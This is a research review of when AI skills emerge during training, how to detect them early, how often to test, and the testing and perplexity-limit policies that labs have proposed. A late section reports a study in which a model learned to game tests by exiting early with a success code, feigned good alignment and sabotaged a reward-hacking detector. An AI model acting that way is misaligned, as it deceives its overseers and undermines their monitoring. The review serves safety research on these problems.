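The averages are geometric means. The formula's largest error is a factor of about 1.6. Across all 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed emergence points, measured in tokens, was 0.986. In a harder test, the formula was fitted to 28 models and used to predict the emergence points of the other seven. Over five such splits, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

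Results from different seeds were closer to one another than to the formula, with standard deviations of about 2% to 16%. These figures overstate how precisely the bend was located. With a batch size of 128, the bend came after about 127 million tokens, between checkpoints at 100 million and 200 million. The three seeds differed by only about 5% there, but that precision came from the fitted lines, because the checkpoints were too far apart to locate the bend so closely.

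The choice of metric made a bigger difference. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how often the correct token was the model's most likely output, a score that doesn't change when the token moves from last place to second. This score rose later than the attention score. Their formula for it predicts about 9,000 updates with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, roughly three times as many as the formula for attention.

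That difference may help explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire skills earlier, while Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size. The attention heads may begin to form at about the same time in models of any size, and larger models may then learn to use them to produce correct answers sooner. The studies also used different tasks, and the estimated effect of size in the induction-head study is uncertain. A tenfold larger model could form the heads anywhere from about 25% earlier to 33% later.

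### Reporting an emergence point

"The skill emerged at 6,400 GPU-hours" therefore gives readers too little information to check the claim or compare it with other results. A report of an emergence point needs to include the metric, the threshold or other rule used to locate the point, the interval between checkpoints, and the spread across seeds. If the team behind the invented curve had trained ten models, it might write: "The probability of the correct answer first reached 80% between 3,200 and 6,400 GPU-hours in the median run. Checkpoints were a factor of two apart. The earliest run reached 80% between 800 and 1,600 GPU-hours, and two of the ten had not reached it by 12,800."

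The two runs that never acquired the skill matter as much as the dates when the other eight did, because averaging only the successful runs would make the skill seem to arrive earlier than it typically does. The error would be worst for small models, which fail most often. A median over all ten runs avoids this as long as more than half succeed. A team with only one run, as in most large training projects, can report the first three items and should add that the spread across seeds is unknown.

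## Whether a skill can be detected before it shows in the score

A developer who wants to prepare for a skill, or to stop training before a dangerous one arrives, needs some sign of it before the emergence point, while the score is still flat. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that nobody could predict emergent abilities just by extrapolating smaller models' scores. Early checkpoints of a single run pose the same problem, so researchers have tried measuring something other than the score.

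### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose a model tries one problem n times and always fails. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 1,024 attempts, p is 0.29%. A model with that success rate would fail all 1,024 attempts one time in 20, and a model with a lower rate would do so more often. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

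Such a bound is of little use for predicting the rest of the run. Take the S-shaped formula with a starting score of zero and a ceiling of 100%. If the score at compute C is no more than 0.29%, then (Cmid/C)^B must be at least 341. The midpoint, Cmid, is therefore at least 18 times C if B = 2, 4.3 times C if B = 4, and 1.8 times C if B = 10. In the last case, the model could score 50% before compute next doubles. The bound sets no upper limit on the midpoint, and a row of zeros gives no information about B. Fitting a straight line doesn't help either, because a line through zeros predicts zero for the rest of the run.

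### Counting rare successes

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at each problem, so that a very low success rate shows up as something other than zero. Take an invented RL run in which the success rate starts at 0.01% and doubles every 50 steps:

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.6% | 10% | 41% |
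| Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | 30,000 | 7,500 | 1,900 | 470 | 120 | 28 | 6 |

On an ordinary chart, this skill seems absent for 300 steps and then rises sharply, although it was doubling every 50 steps all along. A team that makes 100 attempts at each checkpoint would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from about step 410. With 1,024 attempts, it would have that chance from about step 240. Each further 50 steps of early warning requires twice as many attempts.

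The approach also requires answers that are hard to guess. Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set is right 2.6% of the time. A handful of correct answers on GSM8K would therefore not prove that a model can solve the problems.

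*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that, before RL, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 3.8% of attempts at a reasoning task called BoxNet, but solved 34.0% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Heavy sampling thus revealed some ability on far more problems than the pass rate suggested. After RL on mathematics, the two figures rose to 9.9% and 51.0%. At least 17% of the problems therefore went from no success in 1,024 attempts to at least one, so sampling the base model had missed them.

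Rare successes can also disappear during RL. In the same experiments, the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that pass@1 rose after RL while pass@1024 fell. The Berkeley team attributes this to RL shifting probability between strategies, which can make a rare but valid strategy more common or suppress it. One success in 1,000 attempts therefore shows that the model can produce a solution, but it doesn't show that further training will make the model reliable.

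Small samples can also cause the opposite mistake, making an old strategy look new. The team compared 16 answers per question from before RL with 16 from after, and 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier ones had used. On one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a binary search. By the formula above, though, the model could already have used binary search in up to 17% of its answers before RL, even though none of the 16 sampled did.

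### Training loss as a clock

Pretraining loss falls predictably, so if a skill always appeared at the same loss, a developer could work out when it would appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. It evaluated each model on twelve tests at checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart.

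On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU (a large set of exam questions), a Chinese equivalent, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Model size made no visible difference to the scores at a given loss.

A team could therefore use a small model to find the threshold and then predict when a larger one will cross it. For a fixed amount of training text, the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters is

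L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that no model of this kind can get below, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to the threshold η gives the smallest model that will show the skill:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The answer is sensitive to small errors. If L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, for example, a team that reads the threshold as 2.15 instead of 2.2 will overestimate the size by 42%.

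The larger problem is that the threshold can't be identified until some model has crossed it. The same study includes 28 smaller runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and their scores on the four hard tests stayed close to chance. A researcher who had only those runs would have had no threshold to extrapolate from. Developers can therefore use loss to predict when a larger model will repeat a known skill, but not when a new skill will appear. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that mixture of text and that way of splitting it into tokens, because changing either one changes the loss.

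Average loss also mixes skills that a model learns separately, even within a single answer. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of vectors, each sequence following its own hidden rule. They cut the sequences into segments, shuffled the segments together and marked each one with its sequence's label. When a label came up again, the model had to resume the sequence it belonged to.

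To predict the first vector after the label, the model has to recall which sequence the label stands for, but it can predict the second without the label, by finding which earlier sequence fits the first vector. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence long before they could restart one from its label, and the two skills used separate circuits. Daniels and colleagues saw a similar gap in OLMo checkpoints on a translation task, where the model learned to predict the second token of the answer well before the first.

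The early improvement in average error over each resumed segment might have looked like a sign that recall was developing. Recall did appear later, but through a different mechanism, so the early improvement was not an early stage of recall.

### Bringing the jump forward with fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues look for a skill by taking checkpoints that score at chance on a task and fine-tuning them on examples of it. Fine-tuned checkpoints start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in training. With more examples, this happens earlier still. By measuring the shift for several amounts of data, they can extrapolate to almost no data and estimate when a model given only a few examples in its prompt will start to beat chance.

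They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = a × max(E − L, 0) + b

L is the pretraining loss, b the score at chance, a the steepness of the rise and E the loss at which it begins. With D fine-tuning examples, E follows

E(D) = k (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. Suppose α is 1, k is 0.05 and c is 1.8. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples then begins to improve at a loss of 2.23, and one fine-tuned on 500 at 2.11. For a model with only five examples in its prompt, the formula gives 1.88. A team whose best checkpoint has a loss of 2.0 could measure the first two values directly and use them to predict the third.

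Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the two larger ones to find where emergence really happened. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how early a prediction could still succeed:

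| Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the best checkpoint used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from even earlier checkpoints were off by more than 0.1 nats. One GSM8K forecast was also off by slightly more than that, even though it used later checkpoints than the earliest successful forecast.

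A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly loose. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 2 and APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that emergence lay 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they estimated to be about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). If 0.15 nats corresponds to a model 4.6 times larger, an error of 0.1 nats near that scale could change the predicted size by a factor of two or three. The forecast is untested, because checking it would require training a much larger LLaMA 2 on the same data.

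In one practical comparison, the method used only the smallest models and correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would begin to improve on MMLU before the first. For choosing between training datasets, that order matters more than the exact timing.

A lead of two to four times is one or two doublings of compute. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had forecast scores at 1,000 times the compute, but only for tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve. They don't know why their fine-tuning method works. Fine-tuning might hasten a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They suspect the method will work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills that a small set of examples may not teach.

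### Progress inside the network

Some researchers look for the mechanism behind a skill instead of its results. The best-known example comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time and then suddenly generalises.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

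They then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. For every possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is greatest when c is correct. Here w is a frequency, a multiple of 2π/113 that sets how far the angle turns for each unit. The network adds up these values for five frequencies, and the cosines reinforce one another only at the right answer.

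Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure its growth at earlier checkpoints. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network still did, which isolates the general method. To compute excluded loss, they removed only those five, which shows how much the network still relied on memorization. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped.

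The two measures split the run into three phases. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general mechanism while still relying on memory. In the last phase, weight decay, a part of the training method that keeps shrinking the network's parameters, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped in this phase, after the network had already learned to generalise, so the skill had been developing for much of the flat stretch without showing in the score.

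However, nobody could have used these measures as a warning in that first run, because they depend on knowing the five frequencies. There are 56 distinct frequencies and so 3.8 million possible sets of five, and Nanda and colleagues identified the right set by analyzing the network after training. Once they knew the mechanism, they could look for it in later runs on the same kind of problem.

This is much harder with large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal workings of AI models. They describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Most skills that a developer would want to forecast have no equivalent of the five frequencies.

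### Watching the component skills

A developer might instead watch for the simpler skills that a harder one requires. Liu and colleagues found that 91 small tasks emerge in a similar order across models, and they suggest using that order to check whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. Copying comes first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and factual knowledge, and later multi-step arithmetic.

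The schedule holds only for fixed thresholds, such as 80% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each skill by when a model reached a set share of its own best score, the average correlation between models fell to about 0.5. A weak model can reach half of its own best score very early without being any good at the task. The order of parts and combinations isn't fixed either, since three of the combined tasks emerged before both of their parts.

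Liu and colleagues tried to predict a combined task's whole training curve without testing checkpoints on it. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and averaged this over the prompts it got right, which gave each task a vector. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar curves. They then estimated the missing curve from the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across nine models, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and the typical error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points.

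This R² measures how closely the shapes of two curves match, regardless of their heights. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, R² for the largest OLMo-2 model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average prediction error grew from 10 points to 24. With errors of that size, a predicted curve could cross an 80% threshold far too early or too late.

A more basic reason not to count this as early warning is that the method predicts the score at each step by combining the other tasks' scores at that same step. It therefore fills in a missing curve but doesn't extend it into the future. It also needs prompts that the model answers correctly, and Liu and colleagues left out tasks whose scores hardly changed during training, most of which involved spelling a word backwards. A developer would most want a forecast for tasks with such flat curves.

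### A long flat stretch in RL

Most of this evidence comes from pretraining or toy problems. In RL the flat stretch is harder to escape, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems called DELTA, partly to find out whether RL can teach a skill to a model that never succeeds at first.

The clearest case from Sun and colleagues uses Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The team had 742 of these problems for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct,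 an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

RL that rewarded only programs passing every test made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed for about 100 steps, which raised the full-pass rate slightly above zero, though it was still below 1% (below 0.01% according to another passage in the paper). After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then climbed quickly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

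The runs used 16 H100 GPUs and took about three days per 1,000 steps, or 1.15 GPU-hours per step. The model therefore trained for about 630 GPU-hours before its score began to climb. A team that stopped at 500 GPU-hours would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

RL is likely to start slowly and finish fast because the model learns only from problems with both successes and failures. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model finds about one success every 13 steps. If every problem has a success rate of 1%, about seven of the 48 give mixed results at each step, and at 10% about 39 do. Each improvement gives the model more to learn from, which speeds up the next one. The success rate may therefore have been growing throughout the 450 flat steps, or the model may have found the key idea by chance near the end. A plot with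 a logarithmic vertical axis would help distinguish these possibilities, if the team made enough attempts to measure such low rates.

Sun and colleagues call the climb grokking, but it differs from the addition network's. That network had a perfect score on its training examples throughout the flat stretch, while here the training reward itself was flat.

The jump also depended on conditions that the team could not have inferred from the score. Training on easier Manufactoria problems about matching patterns could replace the warm-up and led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on problems of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not. On PREPEND, a harder family, even the warm-up failed. The share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, and the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

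PREPEND complicates the use of partial credit as an early warning. In both families the share of tests passed rose at first and then stalled, but only HAS went on to a breakthrough. Even on HAS, the model made no further progress while the partial reward remained in place, so a team watching only the share of tests passed would have seen it stop rising and might have given up.

The same pattern appeared with another model and another kind of problem. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same delayed climb on HAS. On a set of problems about simulating bouncing balls, the Qwen model rose from near zero to about 70% at around step 200. It needed no warm-up because it could already solve a few of them. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking such hard problems separately. If they make up 2% of a larger test, mastering all of them adds two points to the average, which is hard to tell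 from noise.

### Skills nobody has named

One encouraging reading of this evidence is that a sudden rise in the score often follows gradual progress, measurable as rare successes, a faster response to fine-tuning or a growing mechanism inside the network. This reading doesn't depend on the mirage argument about metrics, because the grokking network's test accuracy really jumped while its internal measures changed steadily.

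In almost every case, the researchers knew the skill before they chose the measure. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to choose theirs. Researchers could see the loss threshold of 2.2 only after models had crossed it. Snell and colleagues came closest to a real forecast, since they applied one formula to several tasks and checked it against larger models. But they chose their four main tasks because larger models were known to have learned them. Testing on those tasks can show whether the method correctly predicts when a skill appears, but not how often it predicts a skill that never appears.

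False alarms can outnumber correct ones when most candidate skills are not about to emerge. Suppose an internal measure rises before 90% of real jumps, but also rises for 30% of skills that stay absent. If one in ten skills on a watch list will emerge in the next doubling of compute, the measure will give a correct alarm for 9% of the list and a false one for 27%, so only a quarter of the alarms will be right. No study described here reports enough failures like PREPEND to estimate these rates.

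A developer can look for early signs of a skill that somebody has already named. If the danger is that a model will learn to break into computer networks, the developer can write test problems, run the model thousands of times on the hardest ones, and fine-tune early checkpoints on examples. The point at which a skill emerges varies between seeds, so the estimate should be a range of dates. These methods don't work for a skill that nobody has thought of, because there are no test problems or examples to use. The developer can still watch the total loss, but it falls smoothly whichever skills the model is learning.

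## How often to test a model while it trains

A developer who has identified a dangerous skill still has to decide how often to test for it during training. Infrequent tests could miss when the skill appears, but frequent tests use compute and staff time. If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the slope determines how far apart the tests should be.

### Equal multiplications of compute

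Suppose a team tests its model at compute C and again at r times C. Under the formula R = a + b ln C, the score rises between the two tests by

R(rC) − R(C) = b ln r

On a logarithmic trend, multiplying compute by a fixed ratio always raises the score by the same amount. At three points per doubling (b = 4.33), tests at every fourfold increase are 6 points apart. Testing at equal additions of compute works badly by comparison, because the gain between tests keeps shrinking. With a test every 1,000 GPU-hours, the score rises 3 points between 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but less than 0.1 points between 50,000 and 51,000.

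A team that will tolerate a gain of at most g points between tests can solve for the ratio:

r = e^(g/b)

For a tolerance of 5 points, r is 3.2, so a run from 100 to 100,000 GPU-hours needs six tests after the first. If a better recipe doubles the slope, r falls to its square root, 1.8, and the same run needs twelve tests after the first.

Because the model keeps improving after a test, the alarm threshold has to be at least b ln r points below the dangerous level. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) allowed for this by calling for tests at every fourfold increase in compute but setting the safety buffer at a sixfold increase. If the score rises three points per doubling of compute, a fourfold increase adds 6.0 points and a sixfold increase adds 7.8, which leaves 1.8 points for measurement error. A score with a standard error of 1.3 points would be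 more than 1.8 points too low about 9% of the time.

The bound is only as accurate as the slope used to calculate it. On the illustrative ScaleRL curve, the score rises 3 points between 500 and 1,000 GPU-hours. A team that measured this gain would expect 6 points from the next fourfold increase in GPU-hours, but the score would rise by 17. On an S-shaped curve, a safe bound needs the slope at the steepest point, (A − R₀)B/4, which nobody knows early in a run.

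Testing each time compute grows by a fixed factor also leaves increasingly long gaps between tests. On 1,000 GPUs, going from 1,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours takes three hours, while going from 250,000 to a million takes a month. A rule based on compute therefore usually needs a maximum time between tests as well.

### A skill that arrives between two tests

The bound fails for a skill that the model gains suddenly. If the skill follows the S-shaped formula from 0% to 100% with B = 10, and two tests a factor of four apart fall at half and twice the midpoint's compute, the model scores 0.1% on the first and 99.9% on the second. On a test of 100 problems with one attempt each, the first checkpoint has a 90% chance of scoring zero. Keeping the gain between tests below 6 points would require a test at every 2.4% increase in compute, or about 290 tests over a thousandfold range instead of five.

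Making many attempts per problem gives early warning only if a test falls at the right time. With 1,024 attempts, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success once compute reaches 56% of the midpoint, which is less than one doubling before the midpoint itself. If tests are a factor of four apart in compute and their timing is random, the chance that one falls between those two points is 42%. With tests at every doubling, it is 84%.

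### Which compute to count

Tests triggered by compute growth can also miss RL altogether. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose greatly during RL, but RL added so little to its pretraining compute that a rule requiring new tests at each doubling of total compute would have led to none during that stage.

One remedy is to count RL compute separately, starting from zero. Another is to use *effective compute*, the amount that an older recipe would need to produce an equally capable model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as RL, but it is partly circular because the developer must measure the model's capability to find out whether a capability test is due. In practice, the developer can use a quick automated test to decide when to run the more demanding ones.

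### What developers and regulators require

Early company policies applied the multiplication rule almost directly. All of these versions have since been superseded:

| Policy | Effective compute between tests | Time limit | Gain at 3 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6.0 points |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | none | 3.0 points |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 7.8 points |
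| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | 6.0 points |

Anthropic's 2023 testing rule applied during a training run as well as between models. OpenAI's rule also required new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Later versions tie testing more closely to stages of development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires an assessment of every frontier model that the company plans to release, including models such as o3 that owe much of their ability to RL. It also requires an assessment of agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and it sets no compute multiple. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for regular evaluation without a fixed multiple, and extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

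In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports every three to six months, and the policy also has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed that threshold. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

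Calendar-based rules become less effective as progress speeds up. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a report every six months now covers as much progress as an annual one did before.

In November 2026, Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This leaves time to test the model before Anthropic uses it to build a successor, and the wait applies even if Anthropic never releases the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic supplies the dates and decides which research is exempt as safety work. Anthropic's chief executive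 wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The total includes pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so RL adds to it. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The code of practice for such models (July 2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, calls for lighter tests at trigger points during development. Each company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or access, and the code doesn't set a required multiple of compute between tests. A full evaluation comes before release, and a company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own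 internal processes.

California's SB 53 (2025) partly fills that gap. It requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, counting RL, and that threshold now looks high. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often far less.

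Internal models matter because they can be well ahead of public ones. 机器之心 describes a chart from Anthropic with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best released model. A rule requiring tests only before release would not yet have applied to any of them.

### Misbehaviour has a training-time curve too

The tests have to cover a model's conduct as well as its skills, because both can change abruptly during RL. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks (reward hacking).

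The researchers began with a pretrained model and told it about some ways to cheat, either through further training on invented documents or in its instructions. One was to end a program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appear to pass. They then ran RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be open to such cheating. At checkpoints, they also tested for other kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not rewarded.

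The model's scores on all the misbehaviour tests rose sharply at the point in the run when it learned to cheat. By the end, in about half its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its detectors were 65% as effective as those from a normal model.

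After further training on human preferences, the model behaved well in ordinary conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting was simpler and worked better. The model cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so the timing can't be used to predict when an ordinary run would go wrong. But the experiment suggests a better trigger for testing than a fixed multiple of compute. A developer can continuously watch the rate of cheating on the training tasks and run the full set of conduct tests as soon as it starts to climb. This only works if the monitor recognises the cheating. Tan's check on the Dafny programs, for example, missed some cheating.

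### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting AI development by a measure of the model itself instead of the compute used to train it. The measure is log-perplexity, the average prediction error on a text of n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. OpenAI used its own code as the test text. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

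Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal sets no first limit or date.

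The measure may be useful because new abilities have tended to appear as it fell. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. So the measure might help predict when new abilities will appear, but not which tests to prepare. The timing is also uncertain, because OpenAI recognised the significance of 0.76 only after a model had reached it, and that model may have differed from its predecessors in other ways.

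Loss has an advantage over a FLOP count because it also falls when a better algorithm gets more out of the same compute. Measuring it takes little compute, so a developer can do it at every pretraining checkpoint.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models against their release dates and fitted two connected straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The trend is across different models, so it doesn't show that any one model learned faster during its own training. But it does show how poorly testing at fixed calendar intervals could match changes in log-perplexity. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. A rule requiring new tests after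 each drop of 0.02 would have meant testing about every 11 months before February 2026 and about every seven weeks since.

The cause of the bend is disputed. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, releasing two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep stretch may not last. OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has helped design its most recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape may be an artefact of the measurement. The steep line is also based on less than a year of models.

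Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't reflect RL. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

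| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki acknowledges in his proposal that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and these scores show how large those advances can be.

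Kaplan expects that a limit would also lead developers to game the measure and rely more on RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In summarising the reply, Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Each measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Microsoft is an exception. It uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text, on which its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Microsoft suggests that other companies might report bits per byte instead:

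bits per byte = log-perplexity / (bytes per token × ln 2)

For example, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 and 4 bytes per token has the same value, 0.29, as one with a log-perplexity of 0.90 and 4.5 bytes per token. This corrects for the tokenizer, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

Loss also has a floor, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor. If so, tests spaced at equal drops in loss would be too far apart when they matter most.

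Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks taken after RL, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps to develop the next. Loss could still be used alongside these to trigger extra tests during pretraining. For RL, a developer needs a trigger based on the model's scores or behavior.

### What frequent tests cost and what they can assure

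In ScaleRL's standard run, the model wrote 76,800 answers for training every 100 steps and then 16,000 more for a round of tests, so testing added about a fifth to the number of answers. On that schedule, a run of 6,400 steps would take 64 rounds of tests. Testing at step 100 and then each time the step count doubled would take seven rounds and add only about 2%.

Automated tests take little enough compute to run every time the training GPU-hours double, and much more often for a few dangerous skills. Tests that need human experts can take weeks, so a developer has to save them for the main stages of development or for when an automated test gives a worrying result. It also makes sense to keep the checkpoints between tests, so that if a skill turns up unexpectedly, the team can test them to find out when it first appeared. The team can't, however, undo anything the model did in the meantime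 with access to real tools.

Passing a test at a checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model, because later training can add skills or change behaviour. METR's chart of Anthropic's models includes an early version of one unreleased model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) infers from the dates that this and another internal model are checkpoints of models that Anthropic later released. In each pair, the scores of the checkpoint and the released model differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The gap is small, but it comes from only two pairs, and an average could hide a large change in one skill.

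Later training can also remove a fault found in early tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes early snapshots that would follow harmful instructions from an operator, including requests to help plan terrorist attacks. Later training largely fixed this. The early tests were useful because they revealed the fault in time to fix it, but their results would have described the released model poorly.

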